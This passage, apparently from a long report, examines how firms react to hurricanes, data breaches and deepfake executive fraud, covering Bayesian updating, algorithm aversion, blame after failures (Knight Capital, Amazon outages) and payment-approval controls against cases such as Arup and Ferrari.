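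Dessaint and Matray also compare the extra $15 million with an expected loss of about $0.8 million (a 6% chance of losing $14 million). This comparison exaggerates the mistake, because a firm that wants to cover a $14 million loss from its own cash needs $14 million whether the chance is 6% or 3%. The reversal is better evidence of a mistake. The danger was the same in the first spring after the storm as it was two years later, so managers held the wrong amount at one of those times, and the investors' discount suggests it was in the spring.

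Large firms reacted less than small ones. Dessaint and Matray attribute this partly to easier borrowing and partly to collective decision-making, which they measured by counting the word "committee" in company filings. The measure is crude, but the finding is some evidence against the worry that boards make fear worse.

Professional investors react similarly. *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (Alok, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that fund managers near a disaster avoided stocks from the disaster zone far more than distant managers did, and that the aversion faded with time and distance. *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?* (Fich and Xu, 2025) examined 357,649 votes on environmental proposals and found that mutual funds in areas a hurricane had just struck became more likely to support such proposals at companies the storm had not touched.

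### Breaches at other companies

A data breach at a competitor is also a kind of near miss, but it may give a firm new information about its own risk. Attackers reuse methods that work, so a firm with the same software or habits can learn from the breach. This makes it harder for researchers studying breaches to tell whether a firm reacted out of fear or because it had learned something.

*Widely publicized events and the demand for director skills* is closest in design to the hurricane study. After the breach at the retailer Target, other firms became more likely to appoint directors with IT skills. They did not after the later breach at the credit bureau Equifax. The directors with IT skills whom they did appoint had less experience and higher pay, which suggests that such directors had become scarce. The study assumes that other firms' actual risk did not change, which is harder to defend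 for breaches than for storms.

Garg (2020), in *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings*, found that attacked firms raised their cash from 23% of assets to almost 27% and kept it high for years. Firms in similar industries and places also raised theirs. Because the attacked firms kept their cash high for so long, their response looks more like a lasting change in how they judged risk than the short-lived fear after hurricanes, though it could also be inertia.

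Other studies find reactions that seem useful. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, reports that unbreached firms had fewer serious weaknesses in internal controls after breaches at their peers, and were more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management. *From Shares to Shields* finds that firms with employee stock plans increased active employee ownership by 3 to 4 percentage points after the first noticeable breach in their industry. Firms with more active employee ownership also had fewer breaches.

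The most informative of these studies concern auditors. *Fortifying the nonbreached (2025)* found that auditors who had experienced a breach at one client were more likely to report serious control weaknesses at others. Many of the firms they warned later suffered breaches, and firms they gave a clean opinion had fewer, so the experience seems to have done more than make the auditors nervous. Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, found that when auditors improved their testing of IT controls, their clients became significantly less likely to experience a breach. Some of those auditors had learned from a breach at another client.

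None of these studies measured whether companies removed an approval step, so they cannot show how often fear leads to automation. In several of them, the precaution was a person, either a director, an in-house expert or a more suspicious auditor.

### How far one incident should move the estimate

A simple model gives a benchmark for a justified reaction. Suppose that frauds strike a company at random and independently of one another, at a constant average rate per year. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The company does not know the rate, so it starts with a range of plausible values, which a gamma distribution can describe with two numbers, *a* and *b*. They behave like past experience: *a* incidents in *b* firm-years, where a firm-year is one firm observed for one year. If the company then observes *k* incidents in *n* firm-years, its new estimate is

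**yearly rate = (a + k) / (b + n)**

The formula comes from multiplying two expressions. The gamma distribution gives each possible rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). The probability of seeing *k* incidents in *n* firm-years at that rate is proportional to λ^k × e^(−nλ). Their product is proportional to λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+n)λ), which is another gamma distribution, and the formula above gives its average.

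The inputs in this table are invented.

| Starting belief | What the company observes in a year | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 40 (rate 0.05) | One fraud at the company itself | 3/41, about 0.073 |
| a = 0.5, b = 10 (rate 0.05) | One fraud at the company itself | 1.5/11, about 0.136 |
| a = 2, b = 40 (rate 0.05) | One fraud among 1,000 comparable firms | 3/1,040, about 0.003 |

Both starting beliefs put the rate at one fraud in twenty years, but a new fraud changes an estimate based on 40 firm-years of experience less than one based on 10. It raises the estimate by about half in the first row and nearly triples it in the second.

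In the last row, the estimate falls even though a fraud has just occurred. At the old rate of 0.05, 1,000 firms would suffer about 50 frauds a year, so a single fraud is evidence of a lower rate. The base rate, meaning how often an event happens across all comparable cases, includes the 999 firms that had no fraud. A manager who hears about the one fraud and treats it as a loss at their own company arrives at an estimate of 0.073, about 25 times too high. The availability heuristic encourages this error because uneventful years at other firms do not come to mind.

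The formula also shows how slowly a justified fear should fade. In the first two rows, the estimate takes 19 more years without a fraud to return to 0.05. Dessaint and Matray made a similar calculation to see whether learning could explain the extra cash. They assumed that managers start with a hurricane risk of 6% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, which gives *a* = 4 and *b* of about 67. One hurricane raises the estimate to 7.5%, and half of the increase should remain after more than eight quiet years, but the managers in the study had returned to normal in 21 months. Alarm that disappears this quickly without new evidence is hard to justify, even if its initial size was reasonable.

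### Where fraud differs from hurricanes

The model's assumptions fit hurricanes unusually well but fit fraud less well, because a first fraud incident may reveal a method of attack that did not exist when other firms compiled their reassuring records. If criminals have had a new voice-cloning tool for only a month, 1,000 firms provide about 83 firm-years of relevant experience instead of 1,000. The estimate in the last row then rises eightfold to 3/123, or 0.024. The company's own history is also less relevant, so the company should start with a weaker belief and give the incident more weight.

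Past rates can also go out of date without a new method of fraud. Baksy and Caratelli (2026), in *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium*, count 101 reported breaches at American businesses in 2008 and 4,603 in 2023. Better reporting may explain part of the rise, but a constant rate is still a poor assumption. A company can correct for this by giving old experience less weight. If it gives its past a quarter of the original weight, *a* = 2 and *b* = 40 become 0.5 and 10, which is the weaker belief in the table. A company that distrusts its old records is therefore right to react more strongly to a new fraud. If it thinks fraud is becoming more common, it should also start from a rate above 0.05.

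Fraud differs from storm damage because criminals choose their targets. In Baksy and Caratelli's model, attackers look for firms large enough to be worth the effort and weakly defended enough to be easy to defraud. A successful fraud may show that a company is such a firm. If so, its fraud rate was always higher than its peers', and their clean records are weaker evidence that its risk is low. The criminals may also come back, so a second fraud is not independent of the first. But a company that finds and fixes the weakness they used has lowered its rate.

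Companies also distort the count when they keep their losses secret. If only one fraud in ten becomes public, one known case among 1,000 firms suggests about ten actual cases, and the estimate becomes 12/1,040, or 0.012, four times the figure in the table. Baksy and Caratelli warn that breach records substantially understate the number of attacks, especially at smaller and private firms. They cite a 2016 survey in which 55% of businesses with 100 to 1,000 employees reported a cyberattack in the previous year.

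Someone who relies on old public counts will therefore tend to mistake justified alarm for panic. The opposite mistake is to treat these uncertainties as a reason to believe any number. The estimate from the industry's record stays below the 0.05 the company started with, even after adjusting for either a month-old method or secret losses.

A large reaction to a shock is also weak evidence of error, because the company may have been too relaxed before, and the reaction could partly correct that. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein argues that availability can solve the problem of neglect, since people are far more likely to protect themselves when they remember real failures. Dessaint and Matray found a hint of such neglect in quiet times, when firms exposed to a modest hurricane risk held no more cash than other firms.

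A small change in the estimate can also justify a complete change of policy. A company can raise its cash holdings by 1% of assets, but it either buys a control or does without it. If a control costs $25,000 a year and would reliably prevent a $400,000 fraud, it pays for itself once the expected rate exceeds 0.0625 frauds a year. A company whose estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.073 is therefore right to buy a control it was right to refuse before, although the purchase will look like panic to an outsider.

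That control could be software, a second approver or a phone call to the finance chief. A higher rate of fraud makes every effective check more valuable, including the manager's approval that the board is thinking of abolishing.

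## Whether the human or the machine is blamed

The board has good reason to value the manager's approval more after a fraud, but it may value it less because the manager approved the $400,000 payment. If the payment software had sent the money by mistake, the board would probably be discussing how to have a person check its payments. Even if the loss and the fear were the same in both cases, the company would respond in opposite ways because it blamed a different part of the process.

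### Betting on a model that makes mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave a name to people's reluctance to use an algorithm that predicts better than a person does. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played university admissions officers. They read facts about real business students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

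Before the main task, a quarter of the participants made 15 predictions and learned how far off they were. Another quarter saw the model's predictions and errors, another did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model perform were much less likely to bet on it, although its predictions were more accurate than the human ones. Human predictions had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the admissions task, and 90% to 97% more in a second task about airline passengers. Among people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, yet as a group they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the human's errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the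 human.

Unrealistic expectations of the model are only part of the explanation. In the airline task, people with no experience expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 US states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 17 right and getting about two. Participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, so they may have expected practice to fix a person's errors but not the model's.

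In most of the studies, participants were judging their own errors, so they had an obvious reason to be lenient. Boards might not be as forgiving of a manager who fell for a deepfake. The fourth study is closer to a board's position, because its 354 participants chose between the model and a stranger. They bet on the model more often than people who were choosing between it and themselves. Seeing the stranger's errors lowered their confidence in the stranger from 3.11 to 2.79 on a five-point scale, but did not significantly change their choices.

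### When a person fails the test

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, studied a choice even closer to the board's. They told 594 people about a test in which either an admissions officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 students who would fail to graduate. Another 605 people read about a factory where an analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers. Each participant read about either the human's errors or the algorithm's, then recommended a person or an algorithm for the next five years.

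The researchers also varied which method they presented as normal. They described the normal method as ten years old, used by about 85% of the field and hard to replace. The table shows the share of participants who recommended the algorithm.

| Usual method | Who failed the test | Chose the algorithm for admissions | Chose the algorithm for loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A person | 45% | 52% |
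| People | An algorithm | 11% | 6% |
| Algorithms | A person | 82% | 93% |
| Algorithms | An algorithm | 19% | 31% |

After the same number of mistakes, participants turned away from whichever had made them, the person or the algorithm. Their choice also depended heavily on which of the two usually did the work. About half stayed with a person who had just failed when people usually did it, but very few did when algorithms were the norm. By extension, a manager who approves a fraudulent payment is more likely to be replaced if the company's competitors have already automated their approvals.

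Every participant in these studies saw a failure, so we can't tell how many would have preferred the algorithm without one. The scenarios were invented, and switching methods cost participants nothing. Tariq and colleagues point out that keeping an established method can be rational when replacing it is expensive. Participants also had only two options, whereas a board can keep the manager and add a machine check.

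### How general is the aversion?

Later research has made algorithm aversion look less like a fixed trait. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarizes a review of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need to treat the case individually. Otherwise, they preferred a person. Payment screening may seem to meet both conditions, but the second fails when a genuine supplier changes banks during a merger and needs someone to hear its explanation.

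People may begin with too much trust in a machine. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an adviser, who argued for a right or wrong answer. In the experiment that compared AI and human advisers, AI persuaded participants 83% of the time and humans 65%. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently wrong AI 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, and they could not tell it from a good one.

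A machine's failure damages trust only if people notice it. They notice a website outage within minutes, but a fraud detector may block genuine suppliers for months before anyone counts the complaints. A deceived employee is easier to identify because their name is on the approval when the fraud comes to light. People could therefore seem less reliable than machines even when their error rates are the same.

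Other recent evidence suggests that people trust algorithms too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice from an algorithm about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. The study counted any failure to follow correct advice as aversion, so some participants may have misjudged the problem without distrusting the machine.

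Dietvorst and the same colleagues later found a way to reduce the aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that people will accept an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output even slightly, and that the size of the permitted adjustment hardly matters. A company could use this finding to encourage its staff to use a good forecasting model. It could also win support for automated payments by giving managers only nominal oversight, in the form of an override too small to stop a fraud.

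### How an accident becomes human error

Investigators usually work backward from the loss. The $400,000 left because a manager clicked "approve" after a convincing video call. That was possible because the company let one person approve a new bank account, perhaps because someone had cut the second approver's job to save money. An investigator can stop at any of these points, but the click is the easiest because it is recent, the system logged it and one person made it. Stopping there also costs everyone else the least, since the company can retrain or dismiss the manager without changing its budget. Hindsight makes the manager easier to blame, because the warning signs look obvious to someone who already knows the call was fake.

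Safety researchers have objected to this way of explaining accidents for decades. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators should generally assume operators acted in good faith and made the best judgments they could with the information they had. Accidents can happen even when every component works as specified, because the components can interact dangerously. Kroll and colleagues recall that the American car industry used to attribute crashes to reckless drivers, until Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) drew attention to everyone else who shared responsibility for safety. They also say Boeing reassured regulators about a new subsystem in the 737 MAX by pointing to its record in a military aircraft. The MAX version differed in important ways and Boeing did not tell the pilots, a problem that retraining the pilots who crashed would not have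 fixed.

The same objection applies to blaming the machine, because that also stops at one component and leaves out who installed it, what it had access to and who was supposed to notice the problem. "Human error" is sometimes the correct finding, but a company can accept that a person failed without concluding that the person should be removed. Text messages distracted the train engineer at Chatsworth, and the remedy was an automatic brake that left the engineer in the cab.

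The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with little control over a system is blamed for its failure. The term compares the person nearest the machine to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, that person protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practiced. Much of the later discussion was about the pilots' mistakes rather than the arrangement that had left them so little practice.

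Moral crumple zones can also distort later decisions about oversight. If a company records ten losses as "operator error" when its software displayed no warning in any of them, its files will make the operators look unreliable and the software look reliable. A manager who proposes full automation two years later can cite those files in good faith as evidence for removing the operators who were blamed for the system's failures.

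Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, cite Elish's point that people typically blame the operator of a self-driving vehicle, but they found a different reaction when Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. After one hit a police car in California, journalists blamed Tesla instead of the driver and noted similar earlier crashes, a pattern that is harder to attribute to one careless person.

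### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million on the morning of August 1, 2012. A technician had installed new trading code on seven of the firm's eight servers and missed the eighth. When the market opened, a reused setting activated obsolete code on that server, which kept sending orders because it did not register that earlier ones had gone through. It made over four million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders.

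The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, looked beyond the technician's error to Knight's controls in its order of October 2013. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. It also had no automatic limit to stop orders once the firm had risked too much of its capital. Staff monitored the firm's positions on a screen that had no automatic alarms. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

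People on the loop could intervene during the 45 minutes, but they didn't understand the problem and made it worse. Engineers who suspected the new code removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the obsolete code there too.

The commission fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the first case under a 2010 rule that already required brokers to place automatic limits on their orders. Exchanges developed "kill switches" to cut off a firm whose orders exceeded a set limit. In 2014, after a rival had absorbed Knight, the commission adopted broader rules on testing systems and reporting failures, but these covered exchanges and other market infrastructure rather than ordinary brokers like Knight.

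In Knight's case, the regulator wanted a second person to check the installation and an automatic limit during trading, which left no time for a person to look. Nobody proposed that a person approve each of several million trades. The case therefore does not fit a simple rule that companies add people when machines fail.

### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon's shopping site failed several times in early March 2026. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* cites reported losses of 120,000 orders on March 2 and 6.3 million on March 5. Amazon called its engineers to a meeting, and Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Fortune (2026), Dave Treadwell, the senior vice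 president responsible, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the new reviews as fact and describes Amazon as "putting humans back in the loop".

In its public reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The *Financial Times*, which broke the story, had seen two versions of the briefing note, and according to Fortune, the newspaper found that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Amazon has released no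 data for an independent analysis of the causes, as The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out.

The two accounts of the remedy may be compatible. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of Amazon's most important systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. The Safety Mag adds that changes had to pass automated reliability checks. If these rules covered every change to those systems, Amazon could have added human review after the outages and still truthfully denied having a rule aimed at AI.

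Amazon had blamed human error a few weeks earlier, after the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, an AI coding tool, caused two outages at Amazon's cloud business in December. Amazon acknowledged one brief interruption and attributed it to "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls — not AI", in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. But access controls exist to limit the damage a mistake can cause, so a bad setting is also a weakness in the system.

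The March explanation still blames a user's error, but it is better because it adds that Amazon's systems let the error do more damage than it should have. The case of the engineer who followed the bad advice also shows why "human or machine" is a poor question. An AI tool was wrong, the engineer believed it, the wiki was out of date and nothing contained the result. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance, which may help with the engineer's part. A senior reviewer might catch the bad advice, but neither measure would limit the damage if a mistake got through.

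### What 962 incidents can and can't tell us

Knight and Amazon are famous cases, but most machine failures get less attention. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 associated reports in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses by those responsible. Only five of them met the editors' own definition of a response, which is an official and direct acknowledgement by a developer or an organization using the system. Most of the others recorded statements by victims, lawmakers and others, or comments that journalists had extracted from a company.

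Those comments often shifted the blame to others. When reporters accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing articles by fake, AI-generated authors, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote the articles. A hospital system for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, and its developer said hospitals could tailor the model to their own practice. The official responses were more open, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. But the organizations promised to learn without saying what they would change.

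Outside pressure seems to have mattered more than embarrassment. Detroit police added safeguards to their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, but continued to defend the technology. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that organizations harmed by AI got more substantial responses than individual users did.

This evidence doesn't show what share of companies added a human check after a machine failed. The reports depend on journalism, as Hoffmann warned, almost all of them are in English, and a few editors submitted many of them. If a company quietly restored or removed an approval step, the change would not appear in the reports unless a journalist found out. The tagging of responses also began only in 2023. The small number of official responses is therefore good evidence that companies say little in public, but we can't infer much from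 it about what they do internally.

### What the new reviewer can stop

Whether an added reviewer restores control depends on what that person can find and stop. Knight lacked a second technician, who would have had the well-defined job of comparing eight servers that should have been identical. The discrepancy would have been easy to see, and Knight could have delayed the installation.

A senior engineer reviewing an AI-assisted change has a harder task. One who has worked on the system for years may know that the wiki is out of date and reject the change, but a reviewer who looks up the answer in the same wiki will probably approve it. The number of changes also makes review harder. Suppose a team using AI goes from 20 changes a day to 60, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would then take 20 hours a day instead of just under seven, so a single senior engineer who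 could once review every change properly would have to approve many without a proper review.

Kroll and colleagues warn that many current approaches to AI safety pass responsibility to front-line developers and users. Amazon's reported reviews may have done that, or they may have caught serious faults. There are no public figures on how long the reviews took or how many changes they stopped. It would also help to know how Amazon treated the reviewers, because a company that disciplines reviewers for approving a faulty change and also penalizes them for delaying a release has built a moral crumple zone. A second approver for payments is in the same position if the finance chief complains about every late transfer.

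## Payment approval after deepfake executive fraud

In January 2024, fraudsters impersonated Arup's chief financial officer to press for a quick payment. An employee in the finance department of the firm's Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*, reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put the suspicion aside after seeing what seemed to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues on a video call. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024), police said that everyone on the call except the victim was fake, and that the criminals had used video and audio they found on YouTube.

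According to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, the employee recalled that the "finance chief" spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. The criminals also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, so the request seemed to come through several channels, though the same people controlled all of them. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud after raising the transaction with headquarters, Dezeen reports.

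The employee could have made that check on the first day. If the transfers were of equal size, a call to Britain after the first one would have saved almost US$24 million.

### What Arup has said

Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim. It said the criminals had used fake voices and images but had not compromised its internal systems, and that its finances were stable. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, gave a fuller account in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'*. He called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering", meaning that the criminals used technology to manipulate a person. Out of curiosity, he then tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes and wasn't very convincing, but he was surprised at how much an amateur could do.

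Greig mostly gives general security advice, such as knowing who has access to what, noticing unusual activity, and rehearsing a response so that everyone knows their role. Greig also wants companies to talk more openly about attacks. The interview doesn't cover how Arup approved payments before the fraud or how it does so now, including whether a second person approved any of the 15 transfers, or whether Arup later added a call-back, a waiting period or screening software. The best-known deepfake fraud is therefore no evidence that such a shock makes a company remove its approvers or add more.

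### Attempts that people stopped

In July 2024, an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition. They seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but were sent from an unfamiliar number. A phone call followed, in a voice that imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent very well. Lepido (2024) reports in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* that the executive noticed slight mechanical intonations and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and that the caller then hung up.

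The executive noticed odd intonations in the caller's voice, but confirmed the fraud by asking for the title of the book. A better imitation of Vigna's voice would have removed those intonations, but the caller still would not have known the title. Prakash suggests asking a person on a video call to turn their head or pick up a pencil, which can distort a fake face, though this will stop working once the software improves.

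Criminals targeted the advertising group WPP in the same year. They set up a Microsoft Teams meeting with a cloned voice and YouTube footage, and impersonated the chief executive, Mark Read, in the meeting's chat. They asked the head of one of WPP's agencies to set up a new business, hoping to obtain money and personal details. Marketing-Interactive quotes a WPP spokesperson who credited "the vigilance of our people" with stopping the fraud. That could mean someone spotted the fake, called Read, or found the request odd, so it is hard for other companies to copy what WPP did.

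*The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook*, from the Association for Financial Professionals (2026), an American body for corporate treasury staff, describes a similar attempt at an unnamed company, in which a fake "finance chief" asked for an urgent payment on a video call. The company's "stop, think and ask" policy required further validation, which exposed the fraud. A rule like this is more useful than Ferrari's improvised question because it doesn't depend on the employee feeling suspicious. The employee at Arup was suspicious at first but was convinced by the video call.

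In a Singapore case that police have documented in more detail, the employee intervened after paying. On March 24, 2025, someone posing as a multinational's chief financial officer contacted its finance director on WhatsApp. Two days later the director joined a video call with fake executives and, on a fake lawyer's instructions, sent more than US$499,000. People Matters reports that the director became suspicious the next day, when the criminals asked for another $1.4 million, and contacted the bank. The bank alerted the police. By March 28, police in Singapore and Hong Kong had traced and withheld the money, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025).

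Reversing an action is a form of oversight, and it worked here because the director called within a day. But companies can't rely on reversal. In the association's survey of American organizations, 30% of those that experienced payment fraud in 2025 recovered more than three-quarters of what they lost, while 20% recovered nothing.

### Recognizing a fake

Human oversight of payments can mean recognizing a synthetic face or voice, confirming a request through another channel, or deciding whether the company's rules permit the payment. People are bad at the first task, and a board that learns this after a deepfake fraud may conclude that they are also bad at the other two.

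*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers. People classified material correctly about 56% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They did slightly better with audio (62%) than with video (57%). In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai et al., 2023), 529 people listened to real and synthetic speech. They caught 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only a little.

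Employees on a payment call could be better or worse at spotting a fake than the participants in these experiments. The participants knew that some of the material was fake, whereas an employee usually isn't warned. But the employee may know the real finance chief and can ask questions, which is impossible with a recorded clip. The fakes in these studies are also several years old, and newer ones are probably harder to spot.

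Detection software is also less reliable on unfamiliar fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts. Those analysts are specialists who can take their time, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well a payments clerk would spot a fake.

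Even a good deepfake detector produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a company holds 10,000 video calls a year, one of which is fake, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. The detector will flag about 100 genuine calls and, if it catches it, the fake one. Someone then has to find out which of the 101 is fake, and the obvious way is to contact the person who was supposedly on each call.

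Lists of warning signs have similar limits. On March 12, 2025, Singapore's police, central bank and cybersecurity agency published a *Joint Advisory on Scams Involving Digital Manipulation* (2025), with an annex listing signs of manipulated audio and video. The criminals in the Singapore case contacted their victim twelve days later. It is unknown whether the finance director had seen the advisory.

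### Confirming the request

An employee can confirm a payment request by ending the video call, finding the finance chief's number in the company's own records and dialing it. The employee doesn't have to judge whether the face is real, so this works even against a perfect deepfake, provided that the criminals don't control the number.

Employees often get this last condition wrong. One respondent to the Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026) described a fraudster who posed as a client and sent new bank details. Staff called to confirm them but used the phone number in the fraudster's email. The company avoided a loss because its system failed to update the details and the fraudster's account could not accept a later wire transfer. In other incidents, staff skipped the call-back or asked for confirmation in the same email thread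 as the request. After a routine-looking request from a vendor, one organization sent $150,000 in three payments and recovered $915.

Criminals know that their main obstacle is employees checking whether a request is real. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people over an alleged scheme that took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes how a fake chief executive would ask an employee for help with a confidential deal, then refer them to someone posing as a lawyer at a large firm. One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script, titled "Lawyer Call", for persuading victims not to talk to colleagues. No court has convicted the three on these charges, and lawyers for one of them deny the allegations.

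The fake lawyer gives the employee a second person to consult, so the employee feels that the request has been checked. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, argues that the fraud succeeded because the payment process let a convincing voice authorize a payment, and that the quality of the fakes mattered less. Heaton writes for a technology advisory firm, which has services to sell, but the Arup, Singapore and alleged American cases support the argument. In each, the criminals supplied the confirmation themselves, and secrecy gave the victim a reason not to seek any other.

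### Deciding whether the payment is authorized

Even a confirmed request may be one the company should refuse. Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, lost €95 million in a fraud that began in February 2026, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, then a call in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer. The chairman believed them and told the finance department to transfer money abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong. The bank soon noticed irregularities and recovered more than half the money, but about €36 million is still missing. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment.

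The finance staff at Fideuram received their instruction from the real chairman rather than a deepfake, so calling the chairman back would only have confirmed it. They could have stopped the fraud by calling Intesa's chief executive, who had supposedly made the original request, or by applying a rule that even a chairman can't order such a transfer alone. A second approver helps only if that person can refuse someone senior and knows enough about the deal to have a reason to refuse.

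Approvers can also follow the whole procedure without learning whether an invoice is genuine. Another survey respondent described a scammer who took over a vendor's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed "in the normal way with all approval steps". Someone entered the scammer's new bank details into the system before the treasury department could confirm them. The approvers had no way to know that the vendor hadn't sent the invoices, so their approval was nominal oversight, at least against this kind of fraud.

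That example also weakens the best argument for full automation, which is that fake video calls, flattery and time pressure wouldn't work on a system that accepts payment orders only from authenticated accounts. Criminals can still deceive the person who enters new suppliers and bank details, and once the wrong account is in the system, fully automatic payment sends the money there faster.

### How much of the fraud involves a deepfake

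In business email compromise, criminals hijack or imitate a business email account to get a payment sent to them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the official US figures for 2025, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| Business email compromise, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |
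| Cases with a reported link to AI | 135 | $30.3 million | about $224,000 |

The total was $2.7 billion in 2024, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025). Cases linked to AI made up about 0.5% of complaints and 1% of losses in 2025. These percentages overstate the share of deepfakes in one respect, because the category includes emails written by chatbots as well as cloned voices.

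In another respect, the FBI's figure understates AI's role, since victims can report AI only if they know it was used. The alleged $129 million scheme gives a rough idea of the gap. Spread evenly over three years, it averages $43 million a year, more than the FBI's figure for all AI-linked business email compromise in 2025. Some of the victims were outside the United States, and some may never have filed a complaint. But even if the true figure were ten times the reported one, AI would be involved in only about a tenth of the losses.

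The treasury survey supports the same conclusion. Among organizations that experienced attempted or actual payment fraud in 2025, 70% named fraudulent email as a source and 7% named a deepfake attempt. The deepfake figure was 13% for large organizations with more than 100 payment accounts, though few such organizations took part.

Criminals can also steal very large sums with simpler methods. In April 2026, the chief executive of a Singapore company took a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman of its headquarters, who told him or her to fund an acquisition. Fintech News Singapore reports that the company sent US$36.3 million in five days, more than Arup lost. The chief executive discovered the fraud by checking with the real chairman. It is unclear whether the caller used a cloned voice, but the same check before the first transfer would have exposed the fraud either way.

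A company that buys a deepfake detector after a vivid loss protects itself against only a small part of payment fraud, no matter how much the loss should change its estimate of the risk. Calling a known number to confirm a payment request protects against hijacked mailboxes, fake invoices and cloned voices.

### What companies do now

The association surveyed 465 treasury professionals in January 2026 about their defenses against business email compromise. The last column shows what share of the organizations using each control rated it "very effective".

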